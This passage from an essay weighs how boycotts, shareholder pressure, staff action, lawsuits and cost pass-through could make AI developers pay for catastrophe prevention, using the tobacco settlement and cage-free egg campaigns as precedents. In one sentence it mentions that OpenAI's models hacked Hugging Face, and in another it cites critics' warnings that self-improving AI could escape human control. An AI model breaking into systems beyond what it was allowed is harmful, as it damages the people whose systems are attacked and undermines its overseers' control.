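Very little of the settlement money went to prevention. The US Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 the states spent about 3.5 percent of it on tobacco control and more than six times as much on covering budget shortfalls. The settlement probably reduced smoking mainly by making it more expensive. The companies almost immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, or about 20 percent, which passed much of the cost to smokers. Economists usually find that a 10 percent price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about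 4 percent, so this increase alone might have cut it by about 8 percent. The settlement also banned cartoon characters in cigarette advertising and most cigarette billboards, and it paid for a national campaign against teenage smoking.

The share of adults who smoked fell from 24 percent in 1998 to 21 percent in 2006, and the share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003. But adult smoking had been falling since the 1960s, and many states raised cigarette taxes in the same years, so the settlement can account for only part of the decline.

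The tobacco cases had advantages that a case about AI catastrophe would lack. Mississippi could add up its hospital bills, and decades of research had shown that smoking caused the diseases. The companies could also pay over many years out of continuing sales. The settlement still came 34 years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and millions of smokers died in the meantime.

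## Making developers pay through customers, investors and staff

Customers, investors and staff can make a company pay without waiting for a law or a court verdict. Suppose local builders stop buying the quarry's stone until the barrier goes up, the bank charges the company more for loans, and its best engineers take jobs elsewhere. The company then loses money every week it delays building the barrier.

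The village becomes safer only if the barrier is the company's cheapest way to end the boycott. If the boycott costs the company $3 million in sales, it will spend $1 million on a barrier to win the builders back. But if a $200,000 advertising campaign would also win them back, it will buy the advertisements instead. The builders therefore need to be able to check that the barrier is there.

### The cage-free egg campaigns

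In 2015 more than nine in ten American laying hens lived in cages, most with less floor space per bird than a sheet of paper. Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals asked restaurant chains and grocers to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain date. They usually asked in private first. If a company refused, they attacked its brand with protests, advertisements and undercover footage until it agreed, then turned to its competitors. McDonald's promised in September 2015, and well over a hundred companies followed within about two years. McDonald's finished the switch in its American restaurants in 2023.

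*Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent* (2019), by Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities, is the best-known estimate of what such campaigns achieve. It covers promises that campaigners won between 2005 and 2018 about laying hens and meat chickens.

If all those years were years of hens' lives, a hen lays 300 eggs a year, and a cage-free egg costs two cents more to produce, then each year costs someone in the egg business $6. A dollar of campaigning therefore leads others to spend roughly $54 to $720. Even the low figure is well above the rescuers' leverage of 20 at the quarry.

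Companies have mostly kept their promises. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that run these campaigns, has reported that companies fulfilled about nine in ten of the promises whose deadlines had passed. But that figure counts promises rather than eggs, so a small café chain has the same weight as a large supermarket chain. Some large companies have fallen behind. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, replaced its promise to be fully cage-free by 2025 with a lower target for 2030.

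The main doubt is how much of the change would have happened anyway. About four in ten American hens lived outside cages by 2024, but California, Massachusetts and several other states had banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Campaigners may deserve some credit for those laws, since a grocer that has already promised to change has less reason to fight a ban. Šimčikas also counted the years of life affected without measuring how much better they were. Hens in barns can walk, perch and bathe in dust, but in badly run barns they also peck one another to death.

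### Customers who left ChatGPT

AI developers faced something similar in early 2026. Activists had started a ChatGPT boycott called QuitGPT because of political donations by OpenAI's leaders and the company's government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon over its demand for legal guarantees that nobody would use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI made a deal to replace Anthropic in classified work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

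The next day, 28 February, people uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before. The effect on use was much smaller, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The app's daily users in the United States fell 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but this was presumably in part the usual weekend dip, because the total was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier.

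QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the count included people who had only pledged to quit or shared news of the boycott. If all of them had quit, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3 percent of its 900 million weekly users. By June the app had a billion monthly users, 62 percent more than a year before, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

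In response to the boycott, Altman promised extra safeguards against government surveillance of Americans, although TechSpot thought they left obvious loopholes. But OpenAI could have met all the boycotters' demands by cancelling a contract and asking its leaders to stop donating, without testing its models any more carefully.

Some boycotters may have saved OpenAI money by quitting ChatGPT. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, one commenter points out that OpenAI spends less on computing when free users leave. Their departure hurts the company only if it worries investors. Boycotters also give up something they found useful, a loss that a campaign's budget does not include.

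Large buyers can set more precise conditions. A bank or a government can refuse to pay a developer until outside experts have tested its model. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work that August after months of security testing. But buyers write contracts to protect themselves. The Pentagon has an interest in keeping its own data safe, and months earlier it had turned away a supplier for insisting on limits that would have protected other people.

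### Shareholders and the price of capital

Investors can make risk expensive for a developer by refusing to buy its shares. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which means it sold about 5.4 percent of the company. If worried investors had stayed away and lowered the price by a tenth, Anthropic would have had to sell 6 percent to raise the same sum. The extra 0.6 percent would have been worth about $8 billion, so Anthropic would have had a good reason to take any precaution that cost less than that and brought those investors back.

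If some investors avoid a developer's shares on ethical grounds, others will usually buy them. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that such avoidance raises companies' cost of capital too little to change what those companies do.

Shareholder votes may work better than selling shares or boycotting products. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that selling or boycotting leaves a company to people who care less about the harm it does. A shareholder with a small stake gives up very little profit by voting for a precaution that would help many others, so the precaution should pass if most shareholders care even slightly about outsiders.

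Average support for shareholder proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 7.6 percent in 2026, well short of a majority in both years, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). At Alphabet, special shares held mostly by insiders make up 6.9 percent of all shares but carry 58.9 percent of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data company's analysis, estimates what would have happened if nobody had voted those shares.

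| Proposal at Alphabet | Support | Estimated support without the special shares |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water used for AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |

All four would still have failed, and none was about catastrophic risk. Three asked only for a report, which a company can publish without changing anything else. The proposal about the audit committee may have had some effect before the vote. Alphabet set up a new risk committee in October 2025, which met once that year, and then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal.

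Getting a shareholder proposal onto the ballot has also become harder. After the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff stopped reviewing most company requests to exclude proposals, Amazon moved to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Submissions across the market fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

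Public pension funds tried to influence Anthropic before it went public. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged the company to postpone its share offering until it had dealt with concerns about safety and governance (Law360, *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Anthropic started talking to him but went ahead with the offering in November. Levine had little leverage because the city's stake was worth less than $10 million (华尔街见闻, *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*), and the offering raised 8,000 times as much.

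Even powerful investors have limited reason to care about a catastrophe, because they cannot lose more than they put in. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

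Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also said Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. As evidence of weakened pledges, the Center cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. Anthropic did drop the commitment, but "quietly" is a stretch because the company announced the decision. The lobbying charge also has some support, since Anthropic was reportedly among the companies that fought New York's RAISE Act.

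More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models hacked. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed, as did people who want to stop building it. Other signatories include Oliver Hart, one of the economists who compared voting with selling, and Jeff McMahan, whose account of responsibility would make even a careful developer liable if the danger is real.

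Anthropic's reply defends the company in general terms and does not address the individual charges. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which Anthropic shows that a careful developer can succeed commercially and rivals then compete to be safe.

If customers and investors do reward safety, as that defence assumes, then being called unsafe by a thousand eminent people should have cost the company money. It is hard to find evidence that it did. The offering was the largest in history, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day. Its value later fell towards $1 trillion, but other AI shares were also falling that autumn.

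The statement also gives Anthropic no clear way to satisfy its critics. The egg campaigners told each company exactly what to buy and by when, whereas these signatories ask people to "reject" an attempt to amass power. The more than 100 people who protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing had a more specific demand, a ban on AI that improves itself. Such a ban would cost the company far more than changing egg suppliers cost McDonald's.

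A developer that advertises its safety has more to lose from such an accusation than one that never promised anything. As a side effect, other developers may decide it is wiser to make no promises.

### What staff can do

Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a developer that repels them must pay more or work more slowly. Two Anthropic researchers left publicly in 2026. Mrinank Sharma quit in February, complaining that the safety team faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" (Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026)). Jacob Coxon's departure in September drew far more attention. Within days, the chief executives of leading developers were calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #81* (2026)). But a chief executive can call for a slowdown without slowing down, and Anthropic still had more than 5,000 employees. If the most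 worried employees are the ones who resign, those who stay may be less inclined to object to a dangerous release.

Employees have much more power when they act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. The board took him back within days. The employees had used their power to restore a chief executive whom the board had said it could no longer trust to be candid, and many of them owned stakes in the company that could have become worthless if it collapsed.

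In all, 1,134 employees of AI companies, 533 of them from Anthropic, had signed an open statement on the pace of AI development by July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was willing to sign it too, so it puts very little pressure on him.

Google's employees had a clearer success in 2018, when about 4,000 of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire, but Palantir took over much of the work, and Google later returned to military AI. The other big developers that had once banned military uses did the same, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

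### Why eggs were easier

Customers cannot check whether a model is safe, whereas cages and lead in paint are easy to check for. Developers can also withdraw their promises, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the industry doing. A campaign could still demand something visible, such as letting outsiders test each model before release, but this would help only to the extent that it made models safer.

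Whether a company gives in to public pressure also depends on how much the change would cost. Paying a few extra cents an egg did not threaten any restaurant chain's business, and outside testing would probably not threaten a developer's. Delaying a model for a year might, and a developer would put up with a great deal of bad publicity to avoid such a delay.

The third difference is that the campaigners mostly pressured companies that bought eggs, which could easily switch farms. The equivalent for AI would be asking banks, hospitals and software companies to buy only from developers that meet a stated standard. These companies care about their reputations and have no stake in any one model. But only a handful of developers make the best models, and if none met the standard, the buyers would have to use a worse model or break their promise.

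### When customers go to a rival

Pressure on one developer can help a more dangerous one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, and 14 said they would switch to a competitor, while 10 said they would stop using AI tools altogether.

Whether a boycott lowers the total risk depends partly on where the customers go. Suppose boycotters split as the survey respondents did, and each customer adds risk in proportion to the developer's carelessness. For every 24 people who leave, 14 move to a rival, so the boycott lowers the total risk only if the rival is less than 24/14, or about 1.7, times as dangerous per customer. The survey is tiny, though, and people who leave over price may differ from those who leave over principle.

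In March 2026 many of these customers switched to Claude. People who thought Anthropic was the more careful company could count this as a gain, but the signatories of the November statement might not. The Pentagon had moved its spending in the opposite direction. Customers who leave either company could also switch to xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, all of which received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute. Mistral objects that the grading penalises models that users can download and adapt, even though customers can add their own safety controls.

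The egg campaigners avoided this problem by making the same demand of every company and moving on to the next as soon as one agreed. A campaign against a single developer still faces the problem unless its organisers are known to be ready to target whichever rival gains the customers.

### Who feels the pressure

Customers are free to leave a developer whether or not it is liable, just as they can stop buying the quarry's stone. Organisers who want to ruin a company's reputation need more justification than customers who leave, and they need to tell the truth about the company.

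The people put under pressure can have a complaint of their own. Asking an engineer to resign leaves the decision to her, but publishing her address or trying to stop anyone from hiring her again seriously harms someone who may have joined to make the models safer and is barely liable, if at all. Levine helps look after the retirement savings of city workers such as teachers and firefighters. If he had sold the city's stake at a loss to make a point, those workers would have borne the loss, though with less than $10 million at stake, each would have lost very little.

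## Who ends up bearing the cost

A company can often pass its costs on to others. The quarry company could recover some of the cost of the barrier by charging local builders more for its stone or by cutting its drivers' wages. Making wrongdoers pay is fair only to the extent that they bear the cost themselves.

### A charge on each sale

Elasticity is the percentage by which the amount people buy or sell changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Suppose many companies compete in a market and the government charges a fee on every unit sold. If *s* is the elasticity of supply and *d* the elasticity of demand, both taken as positive numbers, buyers bear this share of the fee:

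*s*/(*s* + *d*)

*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) gives an equivalent formula. If supply has an elasticity of 3 and demand an elasticity of 2, buyers bear 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent, of a fee. If stone costs $100 a ton and the fee is $1, builders pay $100.60 and quarries keep $99.60. Builders buy 1.2 percent less because their price rose by 0.6 percent, and quarries supply 1.2 percent less because theirs fell by 0.4 percent, so the amounts bought and supplied still match. The split is the same whoever sends the dollar to the tax office. If builders had to send it, quarries would have to cut their price to $99.60.

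Developers and customers split the cost, and the side that can more easily do without the other bears less of it. A law that binds every AI developer will therefore probably cost customers more than a law that binds only one, because customers can leave one developer more easily than they can give up AI. In the survey of 69 ChatGPT subscribers, about 35 percent said they would leave ChatGPT if its price rose by 25 percent, but only 14 percent said they would stop using AI tools altogether. Those answers imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.4 for one company and 0.6 for the industry. Both estimates are rough, but the difference between them is clear.

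### Few sellers and fixed costs

The formula assumes many competing sellers, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Suppose, at the other extreme, that a monopolist sells 40 subscriptions at $60 each, spends $20 to provide each one, and loses one customer for every $1 it adds to the price. Its profit is $1,600, the most it can make. If the government charges it $2 per subscription, its best price becomes $61. It then sells 39 subscriptions and makes $1,521. The government collects $78, the company loses $79, and the customers are about $40 worse off. Weyl and Fabinger show that, in general, a monopolist loses the full amount of a small charge, and the buyers' loss is in addition to that.

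When only a few companies compete, buyers can bear more than the whole charge. Competition normally stops each company from raising its price, but a charge on all of them pushes every price up together. Bulow and Klemperer (1998), in *The Tobacco Deal*, calculate that if cigarette companies passed on 110 percent of a tax, their profits would probably rise.

A fixed cost, such as that of testing a model before release, is about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. If the monopolist in the example had to pay $100 for a safety test, $60 would still be its best price, so its owners would bear the whole $100. In the long run customers might pay too, because a large fixed cost can keep new companies out and let the remaining ones charge more.

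Other safety measures, such as software that screens every answer, cost more as people use a model more. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from the tokens, or pieces of data, that its models process. A charge per token would therefore apply to most of what the company sells.

The tobacco companies' first attempt at a national settlement, in 1997, shows how much this difference matters. It would have combined a one-off payment of $10 billion with per-pack charges totaling $358.5 billion over 25 years, but Congress never enacted it. Bulow and Klemperer estimate that the two parts would have cost the companies about the same. The charges would eventually have added 62 cents to the price of a $2 pack and cut sales by about 12 percent. The government would have collected roughly $13 billion a year, while the companies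 would have lost only about $1 billion a year in profit.

### What smokers paid

The settlement the states did reach, in November 1998, also raised most of its money through payments that rise and fall with cigarette sales. *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (Gruber, Hartman and colleagues, 2002) puts the payments to the 46 states at 32 cents a pack in 2000. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) puts them at 33 cents for 2004 to 2007, or 40 cents including the four states that settled separately. On these figures, the companies' 45-cent price rise charged smokers slightly more than the full cost of the payments.

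Cigarette sales fell by about 6.5 percent in 1999, which would have cost the companies around $500 million a year if they still made the 33 cents a pack they had made in 1997. That is much less than the billions they paid the states. The settlement may also have weakened competition, since it made states impose similar payments on new cigarette makers. *Public Policy and Market Competition* finds that the price rise was larger than expected and cannot rule out collusion among the companies.

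Many of the people who paid were poor. A Senate bill based on the 1997 deal would have raised federal taxes by 9 percent for the average household earning less than $30,000, and by less than 1 percent for those earning more. The 1997 deal set aside $75 million a year for events and teams that would lose tobacco sponsorship, but smokers would have received no money.

Higher prices benefited some smokers by leading them to smoke less. Gruber and colleagues value the resulting longer lives in Massachusetts at about $65 billion through 2025, compared with $4 billion in payments to the state. But those gains went to people who cut down or never started, while people who kept smoking as before only paid more.

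The companies themselves would have paid the proposed one-off payment, but not in proportion to their responsibility either. R.J. Reynolds had sold 31 percent of the tobacco since 1950 and would have paid 7 percent of the money. Philip Morris had sold 23 percent and would have paid 68 percent, because it was the more valuable company.

### Investors pay first

AI developers do not yet pass on their costs as well as cigarette companies do. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16,956 million but made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion spent on expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching donations, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

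Anthropic's owners absorbed this extra cost instead of passing it on to customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, while its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. But these figures cover only one quarter, and Anthropic expects to replace its short-term contracts with cheaper long-term ones. Developers could more easily pass on a permanent cost that fell on all of them. Investors who accept losses now also expect customers to make up for them later.

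Anthropic can afford more testing. A $200 million safety programme would cost it a little over one day's revenue. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate without any revenue. A long pause would be harder to afford, because the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It would owe much of that money even if it didn't release its newest models.

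When investors do pay, the loss falls on those who hold the shares when the bad news arrives. By March 1997, fear of lawsuits had reduced the value of R.J. Reynolds's American tobacco business to about $1 billion, less than its expected earnings for the rest of that year. Investors who had sold earlier avoided the loss, however much they had made from cigarettes.

### Staff and taxpayers

Workers bear more of a cost when they can't easily find other work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* suggested that tobacco workers might absorb some of the cost in the short run but probably not in the long run, and that farmers might lose income as demand fell. A leading AI researcher whose employer cuts her pay can quickly join a rival, but an office cleaner at the same company may have less choice. Employees who hold shares also lose money along with the other investors.

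Taxpayers fund the courts and most of the regulators, and share the companies' costs through the tax system. The $10 billion payment in the 1997 tobacco deal would have cost the companies only $6 billion after tax. At the current federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a profitable developer that deducts $200 million in safety spending pays about $42 million less in tax, which the government has to raise elsewhere or do without. Companies generally cannot deduct fines.

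### The cost of waiting

The largest loss from prevention may be the delay of AI's benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is perhaps the most careful estimate of this loss. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and supposes that superintelligence would improve medicine enough to give everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country. People would then live about 1,400 years on average, compared with the roughly 40 years they have left now. On the simplest version of this calculation, they should accept even a 97 percent chance of extinction to get superintelligence if the alternative is never having it.

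Developers and governments usually face a choice between building superintelligence sooner and building it later. About 60 million people die each year, and lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million expected lives. So if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay must lower extinction risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many expected lives as it loses.

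The break-even point depends almost entirely on the assumptions. If a year's delay in AI progress led to the loss of only 1% of those 60 million lives, it would break even by reducing the risk of extinction by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Counting future generations would justify much longer delays, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits of AI. Delaying one company's model by six months may do patients almost no harm if a rival sells something similar.

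Delay can also fail to make anyone safer. Suppose a strict law halves the risk from AI development that stays in a country but drives a quarter of the work abroad. The total risk falls only if the work that leaves becomes less than two and a half times as dangerous as it was. If it becomes more dangerous than that, people everywhere face more risk, including those the law was meant to protect. A law can reduce this problem by applying to every model sold in a country, as the EU's does, because a developer then can't escape it by moving its laboratory.

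### Innocent people who pay

Bystanders spend the same amount whether or not the quarry company passes its costs on to builders, so the rescuers still save $950,000. But the liability discount shrinks. With the earlier discount of one half, the barrier has a moral cost of $500,000 if the company pays for all of it, but $800,000 if innocent builders pay 60 percent. The discount disappears if the builders pay for the whole barrier.

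Costs to innocent people must also meet the stricter standard of wide proportionality. Higher prices usually meet it easily. If 10,000 builders split a cost of $600,000, each pays $60 towards preventing 20 expected deaths. The builders also never had a right to buy stone at the old price, so the increase probably does not wrong them.

Delay is much harder to justify. To count as the lesser evil, it must be expected to prevent more deaths than it leads to. If the right ratio were five lives to one, as in the usual trolley case, a delay that led to 60 million deaths would have to lower the chance of extinction by 3.75 percentage points. One could reply that patients have no right to a cure that a company can develop only by wrongfully endangering everyone else, just as an injured man has no right to an ambulance that can reach him only by driving through a crowd. That seems right, but his death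 would still be a terrible loss, and he would have done nothing to deserve it. It may also matter that nobody knows in advance who will die waiting, so nearly everyone shares both the lower risk of extinction and the risk of dying because of the delay.

### Do people who profit from the risk owe a share?

Perhaps the builders should give up what they gained from the quarry company's wrongdoing, even if they are innocent themselves. Someone who unknowingly accepts a stolen bicycle has to give it back after finding out. *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, 2014) defends a duty to give up gains of this kind. Suppose builders paid $95 a ton for stone only because the quarry company had skipped a safer method, and would otherwise have paid $100. If the cost of the barrier raises the price to $100, they lose only a discount that came from putting the villagers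 at risk. If it raises the price to $103, their past gains do not explain why they should pay the last $3.

Passing costs on to customers works best when the money pays for precautions that their own purchases make necessary, and it works badly when the money pays for past wrongs. The smokers who paid for the tobacco settlement included many people the companies had misled, and someone who started smoking in 2005 had gained nothing from what the companies did in the 1960s.

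Making shareholders bear losses because they benefited from wrongful risk also puts the losses on the wrong shareholders. An early investor who sold her Anthropic shares at a large profit has gained more from any wrongful risk than someone who bought them at full price the next day, but only the second investor loses if a new law lowers the shares' value. A better reason for letting shareholders bear losses is that they chose to risk them and would have kept any gains, though savers whose pension funds bought the shares made no such choice.

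If benefiting from AI in any way made people liable for the cost of preventing its risks, almost everyone would be liable. More than a billion people use AI, and most of them are also endangered by it. It would be odd to make them pay part of the cost of their own protection because a chatbot once helped them with a letter. And a patient who dies while a safer model is still being tested has received no benefit to give back.

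## Comparing the cost of averting AI risk with the cost of aid

A campaign to make a developer take precautions can cost three groups money. The bystander pays for the campaign, the developer pays for some of the prevention, and customers or others who did nothing wrong may pay for the rest. A donor choosing between such a campaign and mosquito nets needs a way to add these costs together.

### Adding up the costs

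Let *b* be what the bystander spends and *p* the chance that the campaign succeeds. If it succeeds, it costs liable people *D* and everyone else *N*, and it averts an amount of harm *H*. Let *w* be the weight of a dollar that a liable person loses, so *w* is 1 if there is no liability discount and 0.25 if that dollar counts for a quarter as much as anyone else's. The morally weighted cost of each unit of harm averted is

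(*b* + *p*(*wD* + *N*)) / (*pH*)

The bystander spends *b* whether or not the campaign works. The other costs arise only if it works, which is why *p* multiplies them. The same formula is easier to use in two parts:

*b*/(*pH*) + (*wD* + *N*)/*H*

The first part is the bystander's own spending per unit of harm averted, and the second is everyone else's. A lower chance of success increases only the first part, because a failed campaign costs the developer only what it spent fighting back.

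Suppose a direct programme against drought costs $100 million and saves 10,000 lives, or $10,000 per life. Suppose also that a $2 million campaign has a 20 percent chance of making AI developers spend $100 million on precautions that would save 10,000 lives. On average, the campaign saves 2,000 lives and makes developers spend $20 million.

| What counts as a cost | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|
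| Only the bystander's money | $1,000 |
| Everyone's money, at full weight | $11,000 |
| Everyone's money, with *w* at 0.25 | $3,500 |
| The same, but $60 million of the $100 million falls on people who are not liable | $8,000 |

The bystander's leverage is 10, so it spends a tenth of what prevention costs. For society as a whole, the campaign is slightly worse than the drought programme, because prevention costs $10,000 per life in both cases and the campaign itself adds $1,000 per life. The campaign is better overall only if the discount is applied, and more than half of that improvement disappears if developers pass $60 million on to innocent customers.

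### Leverage against malaria

The main objection to the argument is that a bystander can get the same leverage against natural harm, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a $2 million campaign has a 20 percent chance of persuading a government to spend $100 million of taxes on malaria control, which would save 10,000 lives. For each expected life saved, the bystander again pays $1,000, and the total cost, including taxes, is again $11,000.

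Governments control enough aid money to make such campaigns worthwhile. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, estimate that the fall in American aid spending may cause between 500,000 and a million deaths. The figure could reach 1.6 million if it is based on the money the government committed instead of what it spent. A campaign that reversed even a small part of those cuts would save many lives, and the government would pay for the aid.

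Campaigning for vaccine funding may save even more lives per dollar. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, asked for at least $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and raised about $9 billion. According to its chief executive, each missing $1.5 billion compromises its ability to save 1.1 million lives, or roughly $1,400 a life. If that is right, a $2 million campaign with a 20 percent chance of winning Gavi another $100 million would cost the campaigners about $140 per expected life saved. Organisations seeking money have reason to give optimistic estimates, but even if the true cost were several times higher, the campaign would still cost less per life than the hypothetical one against AI developers.

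Only the discount is specific to wrongful risk. Leverage alone therefore gives averting AI risk no advantage over averting natural harm, and the fourth step of the argument fails unless developers are easier to charge than taxpayers.

One could reply that developers are easier to charge, because people who wrongfully endanger others have less claim to resist paying. This reply has some merit. States could sue the tobacco companies over smoking, but there is no one to sue over mosquito-borne disease. Voters may also prefer a law that charges a rich company to one that charges them. And a developer that has warned investors about human extinction will find it awkward to tell legislators that precautions are unnecessary.

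Companies resist bearing these costs whether or not they have a right to. Eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000 in the whole year. Much of the companies' money presumably went to other issues, and not all developers lobby on the same side, since Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that lobbies for safety laws. Even so, a few companies that each stand to lose tens of millions of dollars have a much stronger reason to hire lobbyists than taxpayers do. If 150 million taxpayers split a $100 million malaria programme equally, each would pay 67 cents.

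Suppose this resistance halves the campaign's chance of success, to 10 percent. The bystander then pays $2,000 per expected life, twice as much as for the malaria campaign. With *w* at 0.25, the total moral cost rises to $4,500, well below the malaria campaign's $11,000. The discount can therefore make the AI campaign the better choice even when developers are harder to charge than taxpayers, but a donor who rejects the discount would do better to lobby for malaria control.

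### What aid costs per life

A direct programme that saves lives for $10,000 each is not very good by current standards. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that, averaged over the grants GiveWell directed from 2022 to 2024, saving a life cost $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, so ordinary charities probably cost much more per life saved.

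These prices may soon rise. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that the funder Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures had raised their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, compared with the $427 million that GiveWell directed in its 2025 financial year (*Metrics Report 2025*). Once donors have funded the cheapest opportunities, saving each additional life costs more. Reid acknowledges this, though he expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund.

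If aid costs *c* per life, the campaign is the better choice when its chance of success is above

*b* / (*cH* − *wD* − *N*)

If the denominator is zero or negative, prevention itself costs at least as much per life as aid, so the campaign would not be the better choice even if it were certain to succeed. Replacing the drought programme with GiveWell's cheapest and most expensive programmes gives these break-even chances.

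| What counts as a cost | Against aid at $3,500 per life | Against aid at $5,500 per life |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bystander's money | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Everyone's money, with *w* at 0.25 | 20% | 6.7% |
| The same, with $60 million falling on people who are not liable | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| Everyone's money, at full weight | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

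The campaign still looks good to a bystander that counts only its own spending. With the discount, it costs $3,500 per life saved, the same as vitamin A supplements. Without the discount, or if developers pass on most of the cost, aid is better.

### What work on AI risk costs per life

The number of lives the AI campaign would save has so far been made up, and no campaign has a track record from which to estimate it. Researchers have instead estimated the cost of lowering the risk of a global catastrophe by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of human extinction by that much saves 800,000 expected lives. Saving that many people at GiveWell's prices would cost between $2.8 billion and $4.4 billion, so AI work is cheaper than aid if it can lower extinction risk by a basis point for less.

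NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, estimates that technical AI safety research costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each 0.01 percentage points by which it reduces existential risk. The estimate, written several years before its publication, treats everyone working on AI safety as one project. It assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked for an average of three to seven years, at a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and have together lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. Even at the top of the estimated cost range, the research would save lives for about $1,600 each, less than half the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements.

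The assumption about how much the researchers have achieved is the weak point, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that they prevented. They may even have increased the risk. NunoSempere points out that people from the same circles helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI can encourage less careful people to build it.

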